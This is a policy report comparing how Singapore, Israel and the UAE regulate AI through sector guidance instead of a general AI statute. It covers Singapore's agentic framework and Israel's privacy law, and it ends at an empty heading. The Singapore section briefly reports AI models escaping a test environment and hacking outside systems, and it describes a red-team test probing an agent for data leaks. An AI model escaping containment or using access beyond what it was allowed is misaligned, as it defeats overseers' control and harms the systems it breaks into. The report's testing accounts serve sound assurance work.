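# How small technology-exporting states regulate AI through sectoral soft law

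## What is sectoral soft law, and how does it differ from an AI statute?

Some governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by passing a statute written for it, as the European Union (EU) did with its AI Act of 2024. Others apply the laws they already have, and let existing authorities issue guidance on what they expect of firms that build or use AI. Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have taken this second approach. None of the three has a general AI statute. They rely on sectoral soft law, which combines regulators responsible for single fields, such as banking or health, with guidelines that mostly carry no legal penalty of their own.

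The term "sectoral soft law" combines two distinctions, one of scope and one of legal force. A horizontal rule covers AI in every sector, while a sectoral rule covers one field, usually under a sector regulator such as a central bank or a health ministry. A binding rule creates duties that a court or authority can enforce. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gary Marchant (2019) defines soft law as measures that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. His examples include professional guidelines, private standards, codes of conduct and certification programmes.

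Scope does not determine force, and all four combinations exist.

| | Binding | Non-binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Horizontal** | The EU AI Act | National AI guidelines from the UAE's AI Office |
| **Sectoral** | The EU's machinery regulation | Guidelines for UAE financial institutions on "enabling technologies" |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, describes the Act's rules as horizontal. It also moved AI in machinery towards a sectoral regime. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to such machines, and the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation. The UAE examples come from a 2024 survey of AI rules by the law firm White & Case, which describes the AI Office's national guidelines as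 non-binding. Four regulators jointly issued the financial guidelines in November 2021.

Some rules don't fit neatly into the table. The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own laws and regulators, has a binding rule on autonomous systems that applies to every sector, but only inside the zone and only to systems that process personal data. A country without a horizontal statute can also still regulate AI heavily. China has no single AI law, as Chee (2026) points out in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*, but before launching an AI service, providers must register it if regulators think it could shape public opinion.

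### The EU AI Act as the contrast case

The AI Act attaches duties to uses of AI according to their risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, from December 2026, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.
- **High risk.** Providers may sell these systems if they meet strict requirements. The category covers uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, assessing loan applicants and examining visa applications.
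- **Transparency risk.** Users must know when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes need a visible label.
- **Minimal or no risk.** The Act adds no rules for spam filters, AI in video games and the great majority of other systems.

Classifying AI by use works poorly for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other firms build into their own products. The Act therefore gives providers of these models separate duties on transparency and copyright. If a model is so capable or widely used that it may pose "systemic risks", its provider must also assess and mitigate those risks. A voluntary code of practice helps providers comply, so even this horizontal statute relies partly on soft law.

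The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and can demand documents, evaluate models, require corrections and impose fines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, although the 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a larger role over systems built on general-purpose models.

### One hiring tool under two systems

Consider a program that reads job applications, scores each candidate and gives the recruiter a ranked shortlist.

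In the EU, the legislature has already classified software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance discusses almost exactly this product and places it in the high-risk category, even where recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores remain a primary input to their decision. The high-risk duties do not apply to a program that only organises the information in CVs into a searchable database, or to one that only schedules interviews.

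The provider, meaning the firm that develops the tool and sells it under its own name, must then assess and reduce the tool's risks, use data good enough to limit discrimination, log the system's activity, document how it works and design it for human oversight. These duties apply to hiring tools from December 2027. The provider must check that the tool meets them before selling it. For hiring tools, this check is done through "internal control" with no outside body involved, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which draws on the Act's 2024 text. A horizontal statute therefore need not require a government licence. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk tool in the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

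Outside scrutiny begins once the tool is on the market, when national market surveillance authorities can investigate it and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. A rejected applicant can also require the employer to explain what part the system played in the decision. The penalty rules, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces in their amended form, cap fines for breaching the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms. A vendor with a turnover of €1 billion risks a fine of up to €30 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks up to €300,000.

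Now suppose an Israeli vendor sells the same program to an Israeli employer. Israel's legislature has not classified it. In a December 2023 policy paper, the relevant AI-specific text, the government set out principles and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. According to an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, regulators keep their existing powers, while a new coordinating centre advises them but cannot make decisions or enforce them. The vendor does not have to prepare an AI-specific file or pass an AI-specific check before the sale.

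Ignoring the principles carries no penalty in itself. If the tool discriminates or misuses personal data, the applicant or a regulator has to act under employment or privacy law. According to the IAPP analysis, a lawyer's forecast from the policy's early days, regulators may not all act, since some lack the expertise and others may hold back without explicit statutory authority over AI. The forecast is that the main pressure on Israeli firms will come from contracts with foreign customers, and that the government's policy will have only a marginal effect. Sectors do differ in how much reason firms have to follow guidance. A bank needs a licence and so has good reason to follow its supervisor's guidance, binding or not, while a vendor of hiring software normally has no such supervisor.

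The two routes can also meet in one firm, because the AI Act covers foreign providers that sell into the EU.

### What still applies without an AI law

In a state without an AI statute, existing laws still apply to AI. The EU AI Act was itself added to a body of existing rules. Its opening articles leave EU data protection, consumer protection and product safety law in force, and allow member states to keep rules that protect workers better (AGORA's *EU AI Act*, 2024, an unofficial copy of the original text).

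A good deal of other law applies to the hiring tool. CVs contain personal data, so data protection law limits what the vendor and the employer may do with them. Employment law forbids certain kinds of discrimination, whether a manager or a program produced the ranking. A vendor that falsely advertises its product as free of bias may break the law on misleading trade practices. Outside hiring, a bank that lends on the advice of a model is still subject to financial regulation, and a criminal who clones a voice to obtain money commits fraud.

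The dispute is over whether these laws work well enough when software makes the decision. The Commission argues that they offer some protection but not enough, because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached its result. An applicant who does not know that a program ranked her, or on what basis, will struggle to show that it treated her unfairly. White & Case raises a related worry about the UAE, where longstanding laws that were not written with AI in mind now apply to it. As of 2024, the firm had seen no enforcement action against AI operators there.

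This is a strong argument for duties to keep records and give notice, but a weaker one for putting those duties in a horizontal statute, since a narrower law can impose some of them. The DIFC's rule, for instance, already requires those who deploy or operate an autonomous system to give users clear notice of it and describe its purposes.

### The case for soft law and the case against it

Much of the theory of soft law comes from political scientists who study agreements between states. They treat "hardness" as a matter of degree along three dimensions: how strongly a rule obliges, how precise it is, and how far it delegates interpretation and enforcement to a third party such as a court. A rule can be hard on one dimension and soft on another. A powerful bank supervisor may issue precise guidance and watch closely how banks respond, even though the formal obligation is weak. The AI Act obliges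 strongly, but many of its requirements stay general until technical standards fill them in.

According to this theory, hard law makes promises more credible because breaking them has worse consequences. Soft law is easier to agree on and revise when nobody knows how a problem will develop. It also intrudes less on sovereignty and helps parties with different interests compromise. The point about uncertainty applies well to domestic AI policy, but the point about sovereignty applies only loosely, since a government that regulates its own firms gives up no authority.

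Marchant makes the case for soft law for AI in particular. The technology changes faster than legislatures and agencies can write rules, which is known as the pacing problem. It also spans the jurisdictions of several agencies, and some of its risks fall under none. Soft law can be adopted quickly and apply across borders, and several versions can run side by side while people learn which works. Marchant still calls it a second-best solution. Only responsible firms comply, vague wording makes compliance hard to measure, and a company can publish principles to look responsible while changing nothing. Soft law also reassures the public less than regulation does.

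In 2019 he thought it safe to predict that, short of a disaster, there would be no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, and it entered into force in 2024. But the pacing problem continued after the Act passed. In the 2026 amending regulation, the EU acknowledged that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, that compliance was a heavier burden than expected, and that the law needed changes before its high-risk rules had begun to apply. The EU has shown that a legislature can pass a horizontal AI statute, but it is still unclear whether a legislature can keep one up to date.

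The best count of AI soft law suggests that follow-through is weak. *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant for Brookings, describes a database of 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them in the last three years. Public bodies created 36%, so soft law is not only industry self-regulation. Only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The figures describe documents, so they don't show whether a programme used the mechanism it named or had influence without naming one. They also predate the spread of generative AI.

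The effectiveness of guidance therefore depends largely on whether someone other than its issuer has a reason to insist on it. Drawing on the same database, the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* finds that soft law is more effective when indirect enforcement is credible and the rules are seen as legitimate. Marchant lists several possible enforcers. Insurers can require risk management as a condition of cover, customers can demand certification, and courts can treat a voluntary standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires. An authority that polices deceptive business practices can act against a company that breaks a public promise to follow a code.

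Soft law can also become binding law over time. Marchant gives a limited early example for AI. In 2018, California's legislature adopted a resolution supporting a set of AI principles, but the resolution imposed no duty on anyone.

### Which states count as small technology exporters

A small technology-exporting state is one with a small home market that either has technology firms earning much of their revenue abroad or promotes itself as a technology hub. The definition covers more countries than the three compared here. Estonia and Ireland would qualify, for example, but as EU members they are subject to the AI Act, whatever they might have chosen alone.

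High technology accounts for 18% of Israel's GDP, nearly twice the US share, and half of its exports, according to a 2023 report by the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, cited in the IAPP analysis. Israeli companies therefore have to satisfy foreign customers and regulators, whatever Israeli law requires.

Singapore is a small, export-heavy city-state. It has about six million people, and its exports of goods and services are worth more than its GDP, partly because so much trade passes through it. It also competes to host the regional operations of foreign technology companies, so its rules have to suit those companies as well as domestic ones.

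The UAE fits this group mainly as a hub. Oil and gas still produced about a quarter of its GDP in 2024, and its place in AI owes more to state ambition and investment than to established software exporters. White & Case describes the government as determined to lead the world in AI. The country's free zones, some with their own commercial laws and regulators, are part of what it offers foreign companies.

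## How does Singapore govern AI without a general AI law?

Most of Singapore's cross-sector AI guidance comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that both regulates and promotes the technology and media industries. This guidance is voluntary, but companies must obey older statutes that apply whether or not they use AI, and a few newer ones that Parliament passed to address particular harms. IMDA's parent ministry, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), judges when guidance is no longer enough. The clearest account of how it decides is in its replies to members of Parliament (MPs) in 2025 and 2026.

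### From the 2019 framework to AI agents

Singapore published its first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a revised edition a year later. Its main principle is that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair. Most of the text is advice on how companies can put this into practice, such as who should answer for a system and what to tell customers. A company decides how much control a human should keep by considering how likely harm is and how serious it would be. An online shop can let software recommend products without supervision, since a poor suggestion does the customer little harm. A person should approve each decision where an error could do serious damage.

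That advice suits a company that builds or buys a system for one purpose, but it suits generative AI less well because a company that offers a chatbot usually hasn't trained the underlying model. In May 2024, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, therefore published a separate framework for generative AI that covers the whole supply chain. Its nine areas include training data, incident reporting, independent testing and ways of marking AI-generated content. Under the framework, developers and deployers should share responsibility according to how much control each has, and developers should publish basic safety information in a standard form, similar to a food label. Some areas, such as safety research, are more the responsibility of governments and laboratories than of ordinary businesses.

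The newest framework covers AI agents, which plan several steps and act on other systems, for example by updating a customer database or making a payment. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), no other country had yet produced a comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is dated 20 May and was updated on 5 June. More than 60 companies commented on the January version, and in response IMDA added advice on the risks of several agents working together and on how small changes to one agent can disrupt others.

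### What the agentic framework asks of a company

The framework has four parts. The first, on assessing and bounding risk, starts with whether a task suits an agent. IMDA lists factors that make a mistake more damaging, such as access to sensitive data or the power to take irreversible actions, and factors that make a mistake more likely, such as a complicated task or the freedom to choose each step. The risk is low for an agent that summarises internal meetings and high for one that executes financial transactions.

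The company should then give the agent only the tools and data that its task requires. IMDA prefers hard limits to written instructions, so if an agent must not use a certain tool, the company should block its access rather than tell it not to use the tool. Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a person or department accountable for it, and no more authority than the person it acts for.

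Dayos, a Singapore software company, applied this thinking to its IT help desk. It scored each type of request by how much damage an error would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. An AI agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

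In the part on human accountability, IMDA recommends that a company decide what its managers, engineers, security staff and users are each responsible for, and that its contracts with vendors set out what each side is responsible for. A person should approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. IMDA recognises that approval can become a formality, because people who have seen a system work well tend to stop checking it. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they spend on each one. Reviewers who almost never object, or who approve within seconds, may not be checking the proposals properly.

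One of IMDA's examples is X0PA, which sells AI recruitment software similar to the hiring tool discussed earlier. X0PA leaves shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters, shows them the reasons for each ranking, and trains them to notice errors in an agent's assessment of an unusual career. IMDA only recommends this kind of human oversight, whereas the EU AI Act will require vendors to design their systems to allow it.

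A company should test whether an agent completes its task, follows company policy, uses the right tools in the right order and handles errors. It should repeat the tests, since an agent may behave differently each time, and examine the steps as well as the result. A trial by Google and three Singapore agencies shows why the steps matter. The testers had an agent help people apply for social assistance and checked whether it left out personal details that the application did not need. In a significant number of cases it included them. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes judged the details relevant anyway, or assumed that it had to use all the available information. The testers could then write more specific instructions.

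After testing, the company should release the agent gradually, log what it does, set alerts for suspicious behaviour and be able to stop it. GovTech, the government's technology agency, released AI coding assistants gradually. In October 2025 it gave them only to its own employees, for use on lower-risk systems, and did not let the assistants connect to outside tools. It has since begun to extend them to other agencies, with contractors to follow.

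The final part concerns the people who use the agent. Companies should tell customers from the start that they are dealing with an agent, what it is allowed to do, how it uses their data and whom to contact if something goes wrong. They should also train employees who work with agents in how the agents typically fail. IMDA also warns that if agents take over the simple tasks on which new staff learn, a company may eventually have nobody who can do the work by hand when the agent breaks down.

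All of this remains advice, and IMDA mostly tells companies what they "should consider". Companies contributed the case studies themselves, so the studies show that some firms can follow the advice, but not how many do. Because the guidance is voluntary, IMDA can move fast. It revised the framework within four months, and in May 2026 it published guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that had launched with limited security controls. IMDA advises companies, for example, not to run OpenClaw as supplied in critical systems or install it on work devices that hold sensitive data.

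### What AI Verify tests

AI Verify is a toolkit that companies can use to check their own AI systems. It combines software tests with a questionnaire. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) describes it as a way to find out whether AI results are fair and robust. IMDA launched the toolkit in 2022 and made it open source a year later.

The software tests cover fairness, robustness and explainability. For a hiring tool, the fairness test would compare results for groups such as men and women. The robustness test would alter the input slightly and check whether the tool still performed well. The explainability test would estimate how much each piece of information, such as years of experience, contributed to a score. These tests work on models that classify or predict. For generative AI, IMDA offers a separate tool, Project Moonshot, which combines standard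 benchmarks with simulated attacks. It also offers a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. According to MDDI, IMDA was also developing guidelines for testing agents when it launched the agentic framework.

The questionnaire covers matters that software cannot measure, such as whether anyone is in charge of the system and how the company manages its data. It follows 11 principles, and the company records its evidence for each.

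The company then receives a report that combines the test results with its answers. It can use the report internally or show it to customers. The report is neither a certificate nor a licence, and AI Verify sets no pass mark, so the company must decide how much unfairness to accept. Because the company runs the toolkit on its own systems, it does not have to give its data or model to an outsider, but customers have to trust that it chose suitable test data and answered honestly.

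An outside tester can supply some of that trust. Under a scheme called the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an agent belonging to City Developments Limited, a property company. According to IMDA, the testers logged in through seven user accounts with different access rights. Over long conversations, they tried to get the agent to reveal information that each user was not entitled to see. One tester, for example, used an account limited to property data to ask about a hotel's revenue.

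### Chatbots, personal data and healthcare

In July 2026, IMDA issued voluntary guidelines for companies that offer generative AI chatbots to consumers. The guidelines introduce a standard "Chatbot Info Card" that lists a chatbot's capabilities and limits, its safety measures, how the company handles data and where users can complain, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore issues voluntary transparency guidelines for AI chatbots*. The card implements the standard disclosure proposed in the 2024 framework. Consumers can use the cards to compare two chatbots only if both companies publish them, and companies with weak safeguards have the least reason to publish one.

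The same month, the Personal Data Protection Commission, Singapore's privacy regulator, issued guidelines on personal data in generative AI, as Singapore Business Review's *PDCP sets guardrails for personal data in GenAI development* (2026) reported. Unlike the Chatbot Info Card, these guidelines are backed by a binding statute, the Personal Data Protection Act, and explain how the Commission interprets it. The Commission can fine a company that breaches the Act up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. Disregarding the guidelines is not itself an offence, but a company that does so risks misreading the Act.

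Healthcare also combines guidance with binding law. The Ministry of Health published its AI in Healthcare Guidelines in 2021 as good practice for developers of medical AI and for the hospitals and clinics that use it, and has since updated them as AIHGle 2.0. Software intended to diagnose or treat patients counts as a medical device, and its maker generally has to register it with the Health Sciences Authority before selling it. The guidelines therefore matter most for questions that registration does not settle, such as how a hospital introduces the software and supervises its use.

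### Where Singapore does legislate

In October 2025, an MP asked how the government planned to regulate autonomous agents. MDDI (2025) replied that broad laws already covered many AI risks, and named the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act. Parliament has added narrower laws where it saw a particular harm.

The Singapore law that comes closest to an AI law protects elections. Parliament amended the election rules in October 2024 so that, during an election period, nobody may publish digitally generated or manipulated content that convincingly shows a candidate saying or doing something he or she did not say or do. The ban covers both AI deepfakes and fakes made with ordinary editing software, but not obvious cartoons.

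Online crime falls under the Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023. In a written reply of 7 July, MDDI (2026) cited it as a law that lets the police prevent and disrupt scams that use AI. The police can, for instance, order a platform to block an account or remove a post without having to show that the scammer used AI.

For hiring, MDDI relies on the Workplace Fairness Act, which Parliament passed in 2025 but had not taken effect as of July 2026. The Act will require employers to hire fairly and on merit, including when they use AI tools. However, Parliament has not classified hiring software as high-risk, and applicants may still not learn that a program ranked them.

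Most of these laws apply once someone has misused a system or made a harmful decision with it, and do less to control how a developer builds it. This gap came up in February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok. An MP asked whether IMDA would require content filters and digital watermarks for high-risk AI tools, and how the ministry would audit models for compliance with the Model AI Governance Framework. In its reply of 25 February, MDDI (2026) cited existing online safety codes and the upcoming Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act. It described no audits and said that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing.

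### The ministry's test for regulating

Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, asked what would trigger a move from the voluntary agentic framework to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. In its reply of 6 May, MDDI (2026) named no trigger. It said the uses of agents and the appropriate safeguards were still evolving, and that it would watch how each sector deployed agents and adjust the framework as necessary.

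MDDI was more forthcoming two months later, when another MP, Alex Yeo, asked what risk factors or thresholds would justify regulating a high-risk use of AI. In its July reply, MDDI said the need for regulation depends on how people deploy the technology, what kind of harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. If they do not, MDDI said, the government will act once it can design a suitable response. Yeo also asked whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as those about employment, but MDDI made no commitment.

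The election law fits this test well because the harm was specific, existing rules did not cover it adequately, and Parliament could write a narrow ban. Watermarks failed on the last point because the ministry did not think the technology was ready. MDDI also gave sector guidelines a role in the test. It said they "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for later policy. Regulators can therefore use voluntary guidance to try out rules before making them binding. MDDI cited AIHGle 2.0 and the AI risk management guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, had put out for consultation.

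The test has no thresholds, although Yeo had asked for them. MDDI did not say how much harm is enough, or how it decides whether existing measures work. That decision requires evidence, which voluntary frameworks supply unevenly because companies that follow them need not report their failures to the government. The test lets the government act quickly, but companies cannot use it to predict which of their products will face binding rules.

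MDDI gave the same answer to further questions. On 5 August, an MP asked about tighter requirements for agents, and MDDI referred to its July reply. In September, Cassandra Lee asked whether the government would make chatbot disclosures mandatory in sensitive areas such as healthcare or services for children. In its 8 September reply, MDDI (2026) called the chatbot guidelines a "voluntary baseline" and repeated the three factors.

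### The shift in autumn 2026

By then Teo had begun to speak more cautiously about agents. On 21 July she said that the errors and safety issues they cause were not well understood (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Meta and Anthropic later disclosed incidents of their own.

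On 17 September, Teo wrote that AI would in time need arrangements like those in civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe. Without such assurances, she argued, nobody would board a plane, and the industry would never have grown. The comparison points towards binding rules, since regulators certify aircraft and license airlines. But Teo gave no date, and the immediate steps that Lee reports were familiar: better testing methods, more technical expertise in government and practical guidance for companies.

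She took a sharper tone on 2 October, saying that AI companies' own safeguards were no longer enough because malicious users can avoid them by switching to openly available models (CNA, *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*, 2026). *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026) reports that she called for several layers of protection, including stronger cyber defences, human oversight and clear limits on AI.

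Parliament took up the subject the following week. An AI agent's hack of an Australian government system in June had prompted at least three MPs to file questions, according to AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026). Singapore's agencies had reported no such attack. On 6 October, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering stronger safeguards as systems became more autonomous.

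Much of what ministers told Parliament was almost the same as what MDDI had said there a year earlier. The ministry still held that existing guidelines apply to agents (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks and running trials (CNA, 2026, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*). The new element was the attention to high-risk uses as a group, which could lead to binding rules for them but has not yet done so.

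The steps since then have relied on cooperation. On 13 October, K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore had asked major technology companies for full transparency and faster sharing of information about AI risks. He said the companies had generally shown "an attitude of cooperation" (CNA, *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing*, 2026).

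The most concrete work is on identifying agents. An online shop or bank that deals with an agent needs to know whose agent it is and what it may do. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, described several projects to Parliament on 4 November. The Monetary Authority is working with banks and AI firms on a system that would check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and other companies whether the internet's domain name system could also identify agents. GovTech is building an internal register of the agents that public agencies use and the officers responsible for them.

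Lau was responding to Tin Pei Ling, an MP who had proposed a national registry where anyone could verify an agent's identity and mandate. Lau supported the aim but did not commit to the registry. The government will first work with industry and build on emerging standards, then assess whether Singapore needs a registry.

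## How does Israel govern AI without a general AI law?

Israel's main AI policy mostly contains advice for regulators, unlike Singapore's frameworks, whose advice is mostly for companies. Under the policy, each regulator should judge whether AI in its field needs new rules, and should start with guidance where it can. Binding duties come from older laws, especially the privacy statute, and from court rulings.

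### The "responsible innovation" policy of 2023

In August 2021, a cabinet decision, *Government Resolution No. 212*, put the minister of innovation, science and technology in charge of civilian AI policy, including regulation and ethics. The minister had to take account of accepted international principles, such as those adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The ministry wrote the policy with the Ministry of Justice, consulted the public on a draft in November 2022 and released the final version, *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2023.

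The policy covers AI in the private sector and identifies seven challenges: discrimination, human oversight, explainability, disclosure, safety, accountability and privacy. For several of them, it describes a trade-off and leaves regulators to resolve it. For example, a human reviewer can catch a system's mistakes, but reviewing every decision would cancel much of the benefit of automation. An explanation can reveal that a decision was arbitrary, but it may be expensive to produce and may expose trade secrets.

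The ministry then recommends six ethical principles, adapted from the OECD's:

- AI should promote growth, sustainable development and Israeli leadership in innovation.
- It should respect the rule of law, fundamental rights and public interests, particularly human dignity and privacy.
- Developers and users should consider the risk of discrimination, and also AI's potential to promote equality.
- Where possible and appropriate, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system or when one is used in a decision about them, and should receive an explanation they can understand.
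- Systems should be reliable and secure, with suitable safeguards throughout their life.
- Developers, operators and users should be accountable for how a system works, and should manage its risks.

The Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy* points out that some of Israel's AI principles, such as promoting growth, are closer to policy goals than ethical ones. According to the ministry, the principles don't bind regulators or companies, and nobody should use them to interpret the law, which discourages courts from enforcing them indirectly.

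Under the recommendations on regulation, a regulator first maps how the firms it supervises use AI, then checks whether existing law deals with the problems it finds. If not, it weighs the risks of each use against the benefits and consults industry, academics and civil society. Where possible, it chooses a soft tool, such as a voluntary standard or self-regulation, and tests it on a small scale before extending it. It also keeps its approach consistent with those of leading countries and international organisations. Binding rules remain possible, and the government should periodically reconsider whether it needs a general AI law.

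On export markets, the ministry's English summary gives only a brief reason for following other countries: to "reduce cross-border regulatory barriers". The IAPP analysis adds that foreign rules are still changing, so a rigid Israeli statute could diverge from them and leave exporters to comply with both. This is a stronger argument against a distinctively Israeli law than against one that copies the rules of Israel's main customers.

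The policy also has weak standing within the government. The minister endorsed it and planned to seek a cabinet decision. However, the State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an official audit, found that the cabinet had not approved the principles. Regulators in other ministries therefore had less reason to follow them. The auditors urged the two ministries to update the principles, partly to reflect an international AI treaty that Israel had signed, and to submit them for approval. They also asked the ministries to assess whether Israel needed legislation like the EU's or sector-specific rules.

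### Who does what

The Ministry of Innovation leads on policy and represents Israel in international discussions of AI rules, while sector regulators keep their existing powers. The Ministry of Justice supplies the legal analysis. In December 2022 it published an opinion that copyright law generally lets developers train AI models on protected works without permission, with exceptions such as a model trained only on one author's work. The opinion gives developers an official reading of the law but does not bind the courts. The ministry also helped write a report on AI in the financial sector.

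In October 2025 the Prime Minister's Office added a National AI Directorate. Its first director, Erez Askal, is a reserve brigadier general who commanded Unit 9900, a military intelligence unit that works with satellite images and maps. The Jerusalem Post reported that the directorate would lead national AI strategy and promote "innovation, regulation, infrastructure, and research". Its role therefore overlaps with that of the innovation minister, whom the cabinet had chosen to lead on regulation in 2021. In June 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported that the directorate was expected to help create order through regulation without stifling innovation. Most of its announced projects concern computing power, education and industry.

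### Which coordination bodies exist

Israel leaves decisions about AI to many regulators, who could contradict one another. To prevent this, the 2023 policy proposed a coordination centre under a steering committee of senior officials, along with a forum of regulators and a second forum for industry, academics and civil society.

The Ministry of Innovation founded the centre in early 2024, and the State Comptroller praised the step. But the Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) found that the centre needed more expert staff. The programme still described the two forums as plans, and its account of the centre did not mention the steering committee.

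The regulators' forum was running by July 2025, with about 150 senior officials from some 60 ministries and public bodies. Progress on the forum for outside experts is less clear. In November 2024 the ministry invited experts from universities, companies and civil society to join a national forum to advise on policy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel establishes national expert forum to guide AI policy and regulation*. Five months later the national programme was still proposing a public consultation forum.

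The centre's most concrete product is a July 2025 call for proposals, the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology's *קול קורא להגשת מועמדות לתמיכה בתכנון וניהול ניסויים וארגזי חול רגולטוריים* (2025), which invited government bodies to set up regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a regulator lets companies test a product for a limited time. The regulator supervises and advises each company, and may relax a rule that would otherwise prevent the test. The company can develop its technology in realistic conditions, and the regulator sees which risks actually appear before writing permanent rules.

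The call offered up to 1 million shekels (NIS) in total (roughly $270,000 at 2023 exchange rates). A typical project would receive NIS 100,000 to 300,000. Winners would have to invite companies to take part within six months and report after a year on what they had learned. The centre also promised legal and professional help, which may matter more than the money to a regulator that has never run such a trial.

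Other agencies have started larger sandboxes. In July 2025 the Israel Innovation Authority, which funds technology companies, and the Ministry of Education launched one with an initial NIS 10 million. It lets companies test personalised learning software in state school classrooms (Israel Innovation Authority, 2025). A year later the Authority and the Ministry of Health chose three companies for a medical sandbox (Israel Innovation Authority, *Three Israeli HealthTech Companies Selected to Advance Autonomous AI Systems*, 2026). Their highly autonomous systems handle pregnancy care, heart failure and ultrasound scans at home.

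The Israel Innovation Authority contrasts these trials with the sandboxes in the EU AI Act, which it describes as a final check on products that are nearly ready for sale. Israel's trials are meant for technology at an earlier stage, when the regulator is also still learning. They suit a policy of gathering evidence before making rules, but they affect only the companies that take part unless the regulator later changes its rules.

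### Privacy law as the nearest thing to a general AI law

The Protection of Privacy Law of 1981 applies in every sector, and most AI systems that make decisions about people use personal data. *Israel*, a legal analysis of the 2023 policy by Ben-Israel and Haliva Wasserstein, explains that an organisation needs a person's informed consent or other legal authority to process such data. EU law is more flexible on this point because it also accepts grounds such as a company's own "legitimate interests". An Israeli organisation must also tell people why it is collecting their data, and may use the data only for that purpose.

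The Privacy Protection Authority, which enforces the law, has derived duties for AI from these requirements, including a limited duty to explain AI systems. When a company uses an automated system to process personal data, its notice must explain how the system operates and reaches decisions. This applies where the explanation is relevant to consent and is legally, technically and commercially possible. Without an adequate notice, the person's consent is not informed, and using the data violates the law.

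For the hiring tool discussed earlier, an employer that relies on applicants' consent would have to explain the automated ranking when it collects their CVs. If the vendor later wanted to train a new model on those CVs, it would generally need fresh consent, because the applicants supplied them to get a job. However, the duty to give notice applies only to data collected directly from the person, so a developer that obtains old CVs from another company does not have to notify the applicants. Privacy law also gives little protection to an applicant who consented to the ranking and then received an unfair score.

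In August 2024, the Knesset, Israel's parliament, strengthened the privacy law by passing Amendment 13, which took effect on 14 August 2025. The amendment brought key definitions closer to the EU's and required some organisations to appoint a privacy protection officer. It also let the Authority impose much larger fines, which can reach millions of shekels depending on the type of breach, the number of people in the database and the sensitivity of the data. For certain breaches, courts can award a person up to NIS 10,000 without proof of harm.

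On 28 April 2025, the Authority published its own draft guidance on developing and using AI systems. By mid-2026 it had not issued a final version, and Israeli lawyers writing for Legal 500, a directory of law firms, expected changes. They describe the draft as fairly strict on scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. A developer would need the consent of the people concerned and would have to follow the website's terms of use.

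In at least one case, a district court was more lenient, holding that a property website had not violated privacy merely by copying personal information from advertisements on a competitor's site. The website used the information for the same purpose as its competitor, so the ruling may not protect a company that collects it to train AI. As with Singapore's privacy guidelines, a company that disregards the draft risks breaching the underlying law.

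### Court rulings and pending bills

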